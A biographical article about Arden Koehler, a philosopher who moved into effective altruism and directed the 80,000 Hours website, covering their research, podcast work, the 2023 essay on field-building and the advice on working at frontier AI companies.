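# Arden Koehler: from academic philosophy to directing the 80,000 Hours website

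## Philosophy training and the route into effective altruism

Arden Koehler is a philosopher by training who spent several years running the website of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives research-based advice on careers that do good. They earned a doctorate at New York University (NYU), began writing for 80,000 Hours before finishing it, and later became director of the nonprofit's web programme. Koehler was still coordinating the organisation's recruitment posts in spring 2026, but its *Meet the team* page did not list them on 24 November that year.

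### Effective altruism and 80,000 Hours

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. In comments on the movement's online forum, Koehler describes it in terms of three habits of thought, namely impartiality, scope sensitivity and thinking on the margin. A list of causes would describe the movement poorly because its members disagree about a great deal, including which problems matter most.

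Impartiality means giving a stranger's welfare the same weight as a neighbour's. Scope sensitivity means caring about a problem in proportion to how many people it affects, so that a disease that kills 10,000 people is ten times as bad as one that kills 1,000, even if news of each feels much the same. Thinking on the margin means asking how much one more person or one more pound would add to a cause, which can be very little even for a hugely valuable cause if many people already work on it.

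80,000 Hours applies this way of thinking to the choice of a job. Benjamin Todd and the Oxford philosopher Will MacAskill founded it in 2011, and Todd ran it while it grew from a lecture into a student society and then into an organisation with paid staff. The name is the number of hours in a career of 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. It offers articles, a podcast, a job board and one-to-one advice, all free. According to its 2026 job advert *Recruiting Associate / Specialist*, 80,000 Hours aims to get capable people working on the most urgent global problems, above all the dangers of advanced AI.

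Many people first hear of effective altruism through 80,000 Hours, but Koehler rejects the description of the organisation as the movement's recruiting arm. Koehler writes that growing the movement has never been one of the organisation's targets in their time there. It happens as a side effect, because people who want a high-impact career often find it useful to get involved in EA.

### Berkeley and New York

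Koehler has a BA in philosophy from the University of California, Berkeley, and a PhD in philosophy from NYU, "with a specialisation in ethics and attitudes toward time", according to the guest biography for *Life Experiments and Philosophical Thinking* (2020), an episode of Spencer Greenberg's Clearer Thinking podcast. That biography is the fullest public summary of Koehler's education. The short biography in 80,000 Hours' *Author archive* describes the specialisation in the same words.

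In a profile on effectivealtruism.org, Koehler recalls first encountering effective altruism as a PhD student in metaethics.

Two people who disagree about whether it is wrong to eat meat are doing ethics, and someone who asks what kind of disagreement they are having is doing metaethics. Stockholm University's *Research subject Metaethics* lists the main questions: whether moral judgments can be true or false, what would make them true, whether anyone can know such truths, and whether a moral judgment is a belief about reality or closer to a desire that reality be a certain way. The last question matters because if "eating meat is wrong" expresses a belief, one of the two people is mistaken, but if it expresses something closer to a desire, they may disagree without either being wrong about a fact.

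Attitudes toward time are a narrower subject, and the best-known puzzle about them comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). You wake up in hospital with no memory of the previous day. You know that either you had ten hours of agonising surgery yesterday or you will have one hour of it later today. Most people hope they had the ten hours, because those would be over, even though this would mean nine more hours of agony in their life as a whole.

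We want our pains behind us and our pleasures ahead, a preference philosophers call future bias. The evidence for it includes experiments on ordinary people as well as thought experiments. *Is Future Bias just a Manifestation of the Temporal Value Asymmetry?* lists studies that found it for pleasant and unpleasant meals, the side effects of medication, and tastes, sights and smells. It may not extend to every kind of misfortune. In an example the same paper cites, the philosopher Caspar Hare predicted that he would not care when his wife's infidelity took place, although he would much prefer that she never be unfaithful. If Hare is right about himself, the bias applies to felt experience and not to bad events as such.

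Whether the bias is rational is a harder question. In *Rationality and Time Bias*, a survey of the arguments, Podgorski notes that common sense approves of some ways of caring about time and condemns others, and that justifying the difference is "surprisingly challenging". A patient may dread this afternoon's surgery even when powerless to stop it, which is a problem for the obvious defence of the bias, that nobody can do anything about past pain.

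Another explanation, that time really passes and so future pain approaches us while past pain recedes, looks doubtful, at least as psychology. *Belief in Robust Temporal Passage (Probably) Does Not Explain Future-Bias* tested whether believing in the passage of time accounts for people's preferences and found that it probably does not.

Philosophers usually consider near bias, the habit of wanting good things sooner and bad things later, irrational because they think a mere date is an arbitrary thing to care about. Most of them are more forgiving of future bias, though it isn't obvious that the two views are consistent.

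Both biographies give the topic, but neither describes the view Koehler defended. The two descriptions of their specialisation are fairly easy to reconcile. The profile dates from before Koehler finished the degree, and doctoral students often change subject. The fields are also related, since asking what could make a preference about time correct or mistaken is close to asking a metaethical question.

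There is little record of Koehler's academic work. The biographies do not give the dissertation's title, supervisor or year. A search for Koehler's name on PhilArchive, an open archive of philosophy papers, returns 170 results, but the first 50 in *Results for 'Arden Koehler'* are all by other people, including a psychologist named Koehler and C. F. Arden-Close. An exact match would normally appear near the top, so Koehler probably has no paper there. That would not be unusual for someone who left academic philosophy on finishing the degree.

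Koehler most likely received their doctorate between the spring and early autumn of 2020. In a bonus podcast episode on how much morality can demand of people, 80,000 Hours introduced them as "about to graduate". The episode notes say that *The Precipice*, a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, would come out the following week. The book appeared in March 2020, so the episode dates from late February or March. By the time of Greenberg's episode on 14 October, the biography credited Koehler with the degree. Their work for 80,000 Hours overlapped with the doctorate, since the organisation's archive of it goes back to 2019. The 80,000 Hours biography could suggest that the doctorate came first, because it places Koehler at NYU "before coming to 80,000 Hours".

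### The conference

Koehler came to effective altruism through EA Global, the movement's main conference series. In the profile, a friend suggests that they go to an EA Global conference in Berkeley, and Koehler agrees because it sounds "unusually cool", despite having almost no idea what EA is. In a forum comment, Koehler adds that the friend was a fellow philosophy student, that the two had never discussed effective altruism, and that he presumably thought an ethicist might like it. Koehler also thinks that anyone who referred a friend at the time got a free T-shirt.

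Koehler doesn't give the year of the conference. It was most likely 2016, when the main conference met at the University of California, Berkeley. If so, Koehler went back to New York and worked on the doctorate for about four more years, and the conference began a slow change of direction.

Koehler recalls finding a group of people there who brought the rigour Koehler knew from philosophy to improving the world. The profile containing this recollection was written years later for a website that exists to interest people in effective altruism, and it follows a pattern common in such stories. The more offhand forum comment agrees with the profile on the main points.

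### Chickens and cows

Koehler had a memorable conversation at a workshop about factory farming with a woman who argued that it is worse to eat chickens than cows, because more chickens have to die for each calorie of meat.

The number of deaths per calorie of meat is one divided by the calories a single animal yields. As rough figures, a chicken might yield 1.5 kilograms of meat at 2,000 calories a kilogram, or 3,000 calories, and a beef cow 200 kilograms at 2,500 calories a kilogram, or 500,000 calories. If so, a person who eats 100,000 calories of meat a year, about 275 a day, would eat about 33 chickens a year if all of it were chicken, or one cow every five years if all of it were beef. It would take about 167 chickens to provide as many calories as one cow. Even if a chicken yielded twice as much meat, the ratio would still be above 80.

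So far this treats every death as equally bad. Someone who thinks cows have richer lives than chickens can count a chicken's death as less bad, but to reverse the conclusion they would have to believe that one cow's death is worse than the deaths of 167 chickens.

Koehler describes the argument as being about sparing animals from suffering, but the woman was counting animals, which is not quite the same. Suffering also depends on how long the animals live and how badly. Meat chickens typically live for about six weeks and beef cattle for perhaps eighteen months, so 167 chickens live through about 7,000 days in total, against about 540 for the cow. That reduces the ratio from 167 to 13. The gap is still wide, but a person could close it by holding that a bad day for a cow is fifteen times as bad as a bad day for a chicken. Living conditions widen the gap again, since most meat chickens spend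 their whole lives in crowded sheds, while many beef cattle spend part of theirs on pasture.

A serious objection is that the argument leaves out everyone who isn't on the farm. Beef causes several times as much greenhouse gas per calorie as chicken, mainly because cattle belch methane and need a lot of land and feed. The resulting warming harms people and wild animals. Many people have therefore switched from beef to chicken for the sake of the climate, which is the switch the woman at the workshop was arguing against. Both sides use numbers but disagree about what to count, and counting chickens can't settle how to weigh them against carbon emissions. Anyone willing to eat beans can avoid the conflict, since beans are better than either meat for both farm animals and the climate.

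Koehler does not say whether they accepted the conclusion or changed what they ate. They were struck by the method, because they had never heard anyone apply quantities to a moral choice like that, and they took it as a sign that the woman was serious about what her actions did to real animals. "She was living a moral life in a way I was not", they write, and they wanted to be more like her. The argument illustrates EA habits of thought, since it gives weight to animals that most people ignore and treats 167 deaths as much worse than one.

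### Leaving philosophy

Koehler says academic philosophers argue rigorously and care about good reasoning, but that the discipline is "theoretical by design" and isn't set up to change anything, or even to persuade other people to. Koehler still thinks philosophy is "awesome" and misses it, but they left because they wanted to do something about ethics besides think about it.

This would be too harsh as a description of what philosophers can achieve. MacAskill, an associate professor at Oxford, co-founded 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism. Ord, also at Oxford, founded the charity Giving What We Can, which MacAskill helped to set up. Both stayed in academia, but their influence outside it came largely from writing books for general readers and building organisations, and philosophy departments do not ordinarily hire or promote people for such work. Koehler's point about the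 discipline still holds, though these examples show that leaving was not the only option.

Koehler's route from academic philosophy into effective altruism was a common one. Michelle Hutchinson, who directs strategy and the studio team at 80,000 Hours, also has a doctorate in philosophy, from Oxford, and wrote her thesis on how to set global priorities.

Koehler had a passion for philosophy but gave up the career, a choice that fits the advice they now give to others. One of the organisation's "classic lines", they write, is that people should not follow their passion. Passions change, and people often come to care about problems they had not heard of when they were younger. It usually works better to ask first what the world needs and then look for a way to meet that need that suits your interests. For most people, working time is the largest resource they have for doing good.

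Koehler is unsure that they would be trying hard to do good without effective altruism, and says they were not on course to devote much of their resources to doing good when they first heard of the movement. They are also not certain that they are doing good now, because the effects of their work are hard to predict and might be negative.

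## Research, writing and podcast co-hosting, 2019 to 2020

Koehler started working for 80,000 Hours in 2019 as a part-time contractor. In *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours’ research that might help with job-search frustrations* (2019), a forum post of 16 April, Koehler said they were writing articles for the organisation and planned to join full-time that September. They probably did, although in a 2025 forum comment they say they joined five years earlier, which would be 2020. The five years is probably a rounded figure, because Koehler was interviewing guests on the organisation's podcast by December 2019. Their title in these years was researcher.

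### The trouble with a big list

Earlier in 2019 a forum user had written about how hard it was to get a job at an effective altruism organisation, and many others shared the frustration. In an April post, Koehler asked whether 80,000 Hours had contributed to the problem. Koehler had no survey to draw on, and reasoned from what the organisation had published and from their own experience of the job market.

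They argued that the problem arose partly because 80,000 Hours' staff heard about nearly every vacancy at EA organisations but never heard about many excellent jobs elsewhere. Readers could easily take a job's absence from the website as a judgement against it when nobody had looked into it. Koehler thought most people's best options lay outside EA organisations.

Readers had also misunderstood the phrase "talent gaps". 80,000 Hours meant that a few specific skills were scarce, and a very talented person may have none of them. Some readers thought it meant that any capable person would find work easily. Some also misunderstood the organisation's message about "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. 80,000 Hours kept repeating that EA was about more than earning to give. Outsiders needed to hear this, but some regular readers concluded that earning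 to give was a bad choice for almost everyone.

Koehler spent most of the post on a way of thinking they called the "big list", a single ranking of all the world's careers in which a person's place determines how proud that person should be. Koehler admitted to often thinking this way and gave three objections to it.

The first objection is that people's actions depend on one another. Koehler asks whether Norman Borlaug, the agronomist who bred high-yield wheat, had more impact than his mother. If the wheat saved a million lives, and those people would have died had either Borlaug or his mother never lived, then each made a difference of a million lives, even though only a million were saved in total. The second objection is that any universal list would be full of careers a given reader can't enter. The third is that even if the best action is the one that does the most good, the people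 who do the most good don't necessarily deserve the most esteem.

Koehler's alternative is a "personal list" of the careers open to one person, ranked taking into account how others will respond. Koehler answers the objection that people won't try unless they feel bad about falling short by arguing that guilt can't motivate anyone to do what they are unable to do. At most, people should feel bad about neglecting the top of their own list, or about not trying to find out what is on it.

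The post received 57 comments. Michael Plant objected that if 80,000 Hours can say which careers do more good, it has a big list after all, at least for its intended readers. Koehler answered that a list of careers worth considering for a particular group is different from a ranking for everyone, and that readers must combine it with what they know about themselves. The distinction is fair, but Koehler concedes much of Plant's point by making it, since nobody had seriously proposed a ranking for everyone.

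The discussion also produced evidence that supported Plant's side. Several people tried the career quiz on the website and found that it recommended policy jobs in government or the US Congress no matter how they answered. Robert Wiblin, then the organisation's director of research, replied that his team had last reviewed the quiz in 2016 and that it carried a warning. Several commenters had missed the warning, and a colleague promised to make it more prominent.

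A commenter called lexande asked how anyone could build specialised skills for the needs of five or ten years ahead when 80,000 Hours kept changing its view of those needs. Koehler thought the organisation's top recommendations were unlikely to become useless in that time and that a specific plan was usually better than general preparation. Koehler returned to this question on the podcast the following year.

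### Beyond the priority paths

In spring 2020, 80,000 Hours turned much of its attention to COVID-19. Koehler posted a summary of the science to the forum in April. According to the version on the 80,000 Hours website, current to 3 April, most estimates of the share of infected people who die fell between 0.1% and 2%. That range was wide but sensible for the time. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch later told the podcast that the original estimates of 0.5% to 1% had held up.

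Two months later, Koehler returned to the gaps they had described in 2019. In *Problem areas beyond 80,000 Hours' current priorities*, a forum post of 22 June, Koehler (2020) asked which global problems outside the organisation's priorities were worth building a career around. The most pressing problem in general may not be the best one for a particular person, because people differ in talent and temperament. A growing community also has reason to spread out, because newcomers add less to a crowded problem, and the first few people to explore a new one can find out whether it deserves more attention.

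The audio version that 80,000 Hours released in August covers 30 such issues. The organisation said it had not properly investigated them, but that some could be as good a choice for some people as its top priorities. The post was Koehler's highest-scoring on the forum between 2019 and 2024, with about twice the score of the next. The governance of outer space was added to the list after a commenter suggested it.

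A companion post on careers followed on 26 June. In *Consider a wider range of jobs, paths and problems* (2020), Wiblin credits Koehler with most of the work on the lists. 80,000 Hours published the careers list on its own website on 3 August as Koehler's *Ideas for high-impact careers beyond our priority paths* (2020), and Koehler gave a talk on the subject at that year's EA Student Summit. Priority paths were the careers the organisation ranked among its top recommendations.

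To compile the list, 80,000 Hours asked six advisers, including some of its own staff, which careers people undervalued. It included an idea by default if two of them mentioned it. The final list had 14 ideas, each with reasons for and against. This is a reasonable way to find options that an organisation has overlooked, but a weak way to rank them, since two votes out of six is a low bar and advisers chosen by one organisation are likely to share its outlook. 80,000 Hours acknowledges this in the article and calls many of its judgements uncertain.

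Information security is on the list because powerful technologies need protection from theft and misuse. 80,000 Hours thought it might be as promising for many people as the priority paths, and excluded it from those paths only because it had not studied the field much. Becoming a public intellectual can clearly do a great deal of good, but few people succeed at it, and those who spread a mistaken idea can do harm.

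A more modest suggestion is to become personal assistant to someone who does very valuable work. By the article's guess, a talented assistant can make such a person 10% more productive. If a researcher does 50 times as much good as the assistant could do alone, that 10% is five times the good the assistant could do alone. This overstates the assistant's impact if another good assistant would have taken the job. If the runner-up would have raised productivity by 8%, the person hired adds only 2%, which equals the good they could have done alone.

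The forum discussion in June changed the article. The first version recommended becoming a specialist on Russia or India. One commenter suggested countries that might become powerful in two to five decades, such as Indonesia, because many readers were in their twenties and would have the most influence later. The August version adds "another potentially powerful country" and advises people early in their careers to think a few decades ahead.

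Another commenter challenged the entry on formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that software has certain properties. The June version suggested that researchers might prove an AI system had the properties it needed to do what people want. The commenter argued that formal verification mostly catches mistakes in carrying out a design, which are not the main danger from AI. Koehler wondered whether bugs might matter more than the commenter thought, and passed the argument to colleagues who specialised in AI. The August version drops the suggestion and keeps a more modest one about solving parts of the problem, noting that someone would first have to specify those parts formally.

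### On the podcast

Koehler took part in at least seven episodes of the 80,000 Hours podcast in this period. The dates of the two September chats come from Podm8, a podcast directory.

| Date | Episode | Koehler's part |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2019 | 66, the philosopher Peter Singer | Appears with Wiblin |
| 16 December 2019 | 67, the philosopher David Chalmers | Co-host with Wiblin |
| 25 February 2020 | Bonus episode on demandingness | Conversation with Wiblin |
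| Around May 2020 | 78, Danny Hernandez of OpenAI | Interviewer |
| 1 September 2020 | Benjamin Todd on kinds of longtermism | Interviewer |
| 22 September 2020 | Todd on the core of effective altruism | Conversation with Todd |
| Autumn 2020 | Todd on what the EA community needs | Conversation with Todd |

Wiblin, Koehler and Harris published the Chalmers interview as *David Chalmers on the nature and ethics of consciousness* (2019). It covered the main theories of consciousness and their ethical implications. If insects are conscious, for example, people may already be treating them atrociously. At the time, the interview was the show's longest episode and, according to 80,000 Hours, the team's favourite. Koehler and Hernandez discussed measurements of progress in AI, which experts to believe, and the value of expertise in computer hardware. Hardware was also one of the 14 career ideas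 that summer.

The February conversation, Wiblin, Koehler and Harris's *Bonus episode* (2020), was about how demanding morality can be. Utilitarians hold that the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing. Taken strictly, this means it is wrong to spend £50 on dinner if the money would do more good elsewhere, as it nearly always would. Critics say the theory is too demanding to be true.

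The show notes from 80,000 Hours list three questions, but not which speaker took which side. One is whether a person who won't be completely moral should try to be a bit more moral or give up. Giving up makes sense only if all wrongdoing is equally bad. A utilitarian can instead say that someone who gives away 10% of their income does better than someone who gives nothing, even if both fall short.

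Another question is how frugally we should ask people to live. This differs from how frugally it would be best for them to live, because demanding too much may put people off giving anything. The third is whether to feel angry about injustice. Anger could be justified because it leads people to act, or because it is the fitting response to a wrong, even if it doesn't help. Koehler had touched on a similar choice in the April 2019 post, arguing against feeling bad about impossible careers partly because the feeling would do no good.

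### Four kinds of longtermism

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. In *Benjamin Todd on varieties of longtermism* (2020), Koehler, Todd and colleagues discussed how people who accept this view can still disagree about what to do. Wiblin warned in the introduction that Todd's remarks were not official positions.

Todd looks for moments when people's actions can alter the whole course of the future, and not merely bring progress forward. Following MacAskill, he says that a moment is influential if a lot is at stake, people can affect the outcome, and they know what the moment is. He then distinguishes four positions:

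- Patient longtermists think the present is no more influential than later times. They favour saving money, research into priorities, and building a movement that can act when the time comes.
- Broad urgent longtermists think crucial moments will come in the next few decades but don't know which they will be. They try to reduce general sources of danger, such as war between great powers.
- Targeted urgent longtermists focused on existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, think they know the main dangers. 80,000 Hours then concentrated on AI, biological risks, nuclear weapons and extreme climate change.
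- Other targeted urgent longtermists worry about lasting changes short of catastrophe. The design of AI might, for example, lock in values that leave the future 79% as good as it could be instead of 80%.

Todd leaned towards the third position, with patience as his second choice. Koehler did not choose one, but questioned whether the categories were coherent. If knowledge is part of what makes a moment influential, they asked, how can someone who doesn't know what the key moments are believe that now is the time to act? Todd said the other two conditions might outweigh the missing knowledge, but granted that ignorance counts in favour of patience. Koehler offered a different defence, that people watching for the key moments might recognise them as they arrived, but Todd thought that sounded more like patience.

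Todd had suggested that when people are unsure whether to favour patience or urgency, patience keeps more options open. Koehler favoured urgency in that case, because ignoring a real emergency seemed the bigger mistake. Todd said Koehler was probably right, since an existential catastrophe would end all options, but he remained unsure.

He then mentioned an argument by the economist Martin Weitzman about discount rates, the percentage by which a benefit's value falls for each year it is delayed. Koehler said they didn't follow its last step. Suppose, for example, that the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. At 1%, a benefit of £1 in 100 years is worth about 37p today, and at 5% it is worth less than 1p. The average is about 19p, the same as at a single rate of 1.7%. Over 500 years the equivalent rate falls to about 1.1%, because the 5% case adds almost nothing to the average. Uncertainty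 about the rate therefore makes the distant future count for more than it would at the average rate of 3%, which helps the case for investing now to do good later.

Koehler also doubted that the dispute between patient and urgent longtermists mattered much for careers, since people plan careers over decades and the dispute is about centuries. Todd agreed that the difference was smaller than it first seems. In one model, someone who thinks the next 100 years are special should give away a couple of per cent of their resources a year, and a patient person perhaps one percentage point less. Someone who thinks the next decade is special should give about 10%, so only people who expect the crucial moment very soon need to act very differently.

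### What 80,000 Hours might have got wrong

In the second half of the episode, Koehler asked Todd where the organisation's advice might be mistaken. His first answer was about lexande's question from 2019, whether to build specialised skills or ones that are useful in many jobs, which he called a big uncertainty. Koehler said the choice depended on how well specialised skills carry over if you bet on the wrong problem, and how useful general skills are if you would have bet on the right one. They added that 80,000 Hours seemed to favour specialists and could be wrong to do so. This was less confident than their reply to lexande, although Todd still thought many of the best careers eventually required specialisation.

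Todd also worried that a prominent list of careers might lead someone who could have been an outstanding psychologist to become a decent economist. Koehler asked why the organisation couldn't just put more emphasis on personal fit, meaning how well someone is likely to do in a job. When Todd said that people remember concrete lists better than general advice, Koehler wondered whether the imbalance was a useful corrective, because most people have been told since childhood to choose a career based on what they are good at. Todd mostly agreed, but feared that devoted readers heard too much about what the world needs. Koehler had described this problem of mixed audiences the year before.

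The largest possible mistake they discussed was longtermism itself. Todd said that without it he might adopt an economist's outlook, which counts effects over hundreds of years but discounts them heavily, and that he could imagine still working on pandemics or AI. Koehler took this to mean that some of the organisation's recommendations did not depend on longtermism. They also gave an argument for helping people now, which was that people who aim to make a difference in a thousand years get little feedback on whether they are succeeding and may go badly wrong.

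Koehler recommended that listeners unsure about their careers try the work or talk to someone who does it. Koehler cited Douglas Hubbard's book *How to Measure Anything*, which argues that the less you know, the easier it is to learn something useful, so even half an hour's conversation can help a lot. In the Clearer Thinking interview that October, Koehler and Spencer Greenberg also discussed how to run inexpensive experiments on yourself and which habits of philosophical thinking are useful outside philosophy.

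## Directing the website, 2021 to 2024

By November 2020, Koehler was almost certainly running the website they had been writing for. In its annual review for that month, 80,000 Hours (2021) lists "Arden Koehler as head of web" among the managers who reported to Todd. The organisation sent the review to its biggest donors that November and released an edited version in May 2021. In a round-up of its 2021 releases, 80,000 Hours calls Koehler "our head of website". The title later became website director and then web programme director, which Koehler uses in the effectivealtruism.org profile.

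The web team researched what it wrote, but none of these job titles includes research. Wiblin, who was director of research in 2019, had become head of the podcast by November 2020, and the review lists no successor. In its review of 2021 and 2022, 80,000 Hours (2023) planned to hire for a senior research role to help improve its advice. This suggests that directing research was not formally Koehler's job, though the new person might have reported to Koehler.

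The 2020 review doesn't name a previous head of web either. Todd describes the appointment as part of a reorganisation to let 80,000 Hours grow, so the post may have been new. He had probably overseen the site himself. When he stepped down as chief executive in May 2022, 80,000 Hours announced that he would continue to advise on the site.

### What the director decides

Koehler is responsible for what the site publishes, how the team edits it and how readers navigate it. Choosing subjects means rejecting many of them. In a forum exchange recorded in *All of Arden Koehler's Comments + Replies*, Koehler agrees that trying to become president of the United States might be worthwhile, but disagrees that the site should have an article on it. Every article takes space, staff time and readers' attention, so Koehler prefers to cover careers in which at least "a healthy handful of readers" could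 succeed.

Koehler also says the team has no formal method for choosing outside advisers. Ideally an adviser knows the field and shares the organisation's values. Experts are usually harder to find than sympathisers, because the team has to know and trust them and persuade them to give up their time, and people who share its values are keener to help. A team that finds advisers this way will hear too little from experts who think its priorities are wrong, a weakness shared by the 2020 list of careers.

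*Open position*, a 2026 job advert from 80,000 Hours, describes a web product lead who is responsible for the site's product strategy, manages its engineer and reports to Koehler. The product lead works with a managing editor to prioritise content. Roles were probably less clearly divided in 2020, when the organisation had about 15 staff.

Traffic roughly doubled under Koehler, but not steadily. The figures for visits and hours come from the 2025 review by 80,000 Hours, and the last column is the ratio of the two.

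| Year | Visits (millions) | Hours spent on the site | Seconds per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3.45 | 108,737 | 113 |
| 2021 | 2.84 | 86,822 | 110 |
| 2022 | 4.59 | 119,649 | 94 |
| 2023 | 6.00 | 153,164 | 92 |
| 2024 | 6.61 | 157,239 | 86 |

These numbers are a poor measure of the director's work. 80,000 Hours attributes the recovery in 2022 to higher marketing spending, and the fall in time per visit would be consistent with advertising bringing in more casual readers. In 2025 the organisation concluded that its adverts weren't attracting promising users as cheaply as it wanted. New writing also helped, with weekly time on the site rising by about 30% in the six months after 80,000 Hours released the second edition of its career guide in 2023.

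The organisation had four chief executives in under two years. Howie Lempel replaced Todd in May 2022. That November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and Lempel left to run 80,000 Hours' parent charity. Brenton Mayer stood in for him until Niel Bowerman took over in January 2024. 80,000 Hours says the interim period made ambitious long-term planning harder. The collapse also meant the website needed changes, because it had presented FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, as a model of earning to give; the 2023 career guide presents him as a cautionary tale.

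### The FAQ and the essay on building fields

On 24 June 2023, during two weeks of strategy discussion on the EA Forum, Koehler posted an FAQ on how 80,000 Hours relates to effective altruism. Mayer and the other programme directors had reviewed it, so it is close to an official statement.

Koehler said that 80,000 Hours is part of the effective altruism (EA) movement but doesn't exist to serve it, and could pursue its mission if the movement disappeared. The website is for roughly 100,000 people, about ten times as many as are in EA, because newcomers have more to gain from the basics than people who already know them. The organisation treats opinion in the movement as evidence but follows its own judgement where the two differ. As a result, it gives existential risk a higher priority than the movement as a whole does.

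Koehler was open about 80,000 Hours' ties to the effective altruism movement. The organisation was then legally part of the Effective Ventures group, which also housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, and its biggest funder was Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with close links to the movement. Koehler also wrote that the organisation's strategy included helping the movement grow, as a way of helping readers do more good. This is in slight tension with their statement elsewhere that growth has never been a target, although an organisation can count on growth without setting a target for it. The movement also depends on 80,000 Hours, which 59% of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey named as important to their getting involved.

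The same day, Koehler posted a more personal essay, *On focusing resources more on particular fields vs. EA per se* (2023), adapted from an internal memo. Some people in the movement wanted to spend less on building a community around EA's general principles and more on building separate fields such as AI safety, biosecurity and farmed animal welfare. Koehler graded each of their reasons for this.

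Koehler found two of them strong. Building fields had become easier, because AI safety was going mainstream and more people in the movement had relevant expertise. And if people had good grounds for being more confident about which problems matter most, a community that keeps asking that question would be less valuable. Some also expected an AI catastrophe soon, which would leave little time for slow investments to produce results, but Koehler thought this mainly supported spending more on AI.

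Koehler found the reasons connected with FTX less persuasive. They doubted that the public thought as badly of EA as its members feared, and wanted to see figures such as the number of conference applications before deciding. They answered the worry that EA attracts people like Bankman-Fried by saying that high stakes and big ambitions probably attract such people, and that a field devoted to preventing catastrophic pandemics would have those too.

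Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had complained that EA puts very different causes under one label that strikes many people as self-righteous and "punchable". Koehler thought that comparing causes was among the most attractive things about EA, and that standing up for what you believe sometimes makes you punchable. They admitted that they might be generalising from their own case, since comparing causes was much of what had drawn them in.

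Koehler's main argument for the general movement was that its members remain persuadable. Suppose 500 people are working on the wrong problem. If they belong to a community that expects them to reconsider, perhaps 40% of them, or 200 people, will move when the evidence changes. If they joined a specialist field for its own sake, perhaps 5%, or 25 people, will. With separate fields, it is therefore much more important to allocate people correctly at the start. Koehler also feared that specialists would find it harder to ask whether their whole field was a good idea, and that subjects between fields, such as the effect of AI on nuclear risk, would suffer.

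Koehler tentatively favoured a modest shift towards particular fields. They thought the underlying disagreement might be about how confident people are that they have found the most pressing problems. 80,000 Hours became more confident that it had, and in 2025 it made AI its main focus.

One commenter argued that the general movement matters more if advanced AI is decades away, because priorities will have time to change. The commenter added that an 18-year-old student needs at least five years before contributing much to AI safety, which would use up half of a ten-year window. Another drew the opposite conclusion about timing, arguing that people who can drop what they are doing are especially valuable if everything changes within a year. A third raised an objection Koehler had left out, that people who build a movement around an abstract idea can easily fool themselves into thinking they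 are achieving something, whereas work on a concrete problem gives them feedback. Koehler had told Todd something similar in 2020 about aiming at the distant future.

### Should you work at a frontier AI company?

Many people who fear an AI catastrophe want to work at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, to make the technology safer. Others think that working there makes a catastrophe more likely. 80,000 Hours first published its advice on this question in June 2023, under the title *Should you work at a leading AI lab*.

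Benjamin Hilton, a former colleague of Koehler's, probably wrote the original version of the article, and Koehler probably wrote most of the August 2024 revision. The acknowledgements in the current text thank Hilton for writing the previous version, and the forum copy of the revision has Koehler's name beside the organisation's. The 80,000 Hours author archive does list the current article under Koehler's name with a first publication date of June 2023, and an online bibliography entry credits it to Koehler and the 80,000 Hours team.

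80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), as revised, argues for taking some jobs at these companies but against taking most. People who make models safer, work on company safety policies or protect models from theft can reduce risk even at a company that is dangerous overall. They get access to better models, more computing power and the colleagues who will use their work. A responsible company might also raise standards at other companies. 80,000 Hours suggests that Anthropic did this in 2023 with its responsible scaling policy, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within about a year.

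The main argument against working at these companies is that nearly every job there speeds up AI, directly or by making the business more successful, and so leaves less time to make it safe. Staff may also absorb their colleagues' views without hearing a good argument for them, or find it hard to leave because of the pay. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it.

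80,000 Hours qualifies the argument about speed by noting that if researchers slow down while the world's stock of chips keeps growing, progress might later come in a sudden and more dangerous jump. It gives less weight to the defence that someone else would take the job anyway. A company usually hires the person it expects to do the work best, so if the work is harmful, that person will probably do more harm than the runner-up would have. Its overall verdict is "it's complicated".

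That was the verdict in 2023 as well, but the advice became more cautious. According to the forum copy, *Should you work at a frontier AI company*, 80,000 Hours decided on the revision in May 2024 because the events of the past year had made it more worried about these jobs. In 2023 it had thought that many roles advancing AI capabilities, especially junior ones, would do no harm. In 2024 it told readers to avoid most roles outside safety unless they felt "awesome" about the company's leadership. It had also originally counted the chance to shape a lab's approach as an attraction, but the revision describes influencing company culture as a bonus at best.

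In 2023 a reader asked which lab to choose, and the author replied that they had no confident view but that having one would be useful. The 2024 revision partly answered the question. It sets out concerns about OpenAI, including the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman and the departure of senior safety staff, and cites a ranking by the monitoring project AI Lab Watch that put Anthropic first.

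Critics still found it too permissive. In a comment on the forum copy of *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, Yonatan Cale quoted the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who had told the 80,000 Hours podcast that joining OpenAI or DeepMind to gain experience or influence by building more capable systems was "indefensible and insane" for anyone who shared his fears. Mowshowitz said this before the revision, which brought the article much closer to his view. He accepted real safety jobs, and the remaining disagreement is over whether a capabilities job can ever be justified.

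Cale added that much of the work labelled as safety research also makes AI more capable. Neel Nanda, who leads a safety team at Google DeepMind, agreed but thought this was the wrong test, because an honest model is both safer and more useful. He thought people should ask how much a project adds to safety relative to capabilities. Cale wanted researchers to keep such results from the labs. Nanda replied that safety research achieves nothing unless the labs use it, which seems right for techniques that have to be built into a model.

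Pivocajs, another commenter, argued that readers would assume the warnings applied to other people, and suggested telling 95% of those who could get such a job not to take it. The number is a guess, but the criticism is good, because "it's complicated" lets the people most tempted by the salary decide in their own favour. JackM, by contrast, objected to the reasoning about replacements, arguing that a cautious person in a capabilities job might build the same system more safely than the runner-up would, and be quicker to raise concerns.

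Koehler doesn't appear among those who replied. In a separate forum comment, Koehler calls it reasonable to disagree with 80,000 Hours about AI companies, reports worrying about the question a lot, and accepts that the organisation could be wrong.

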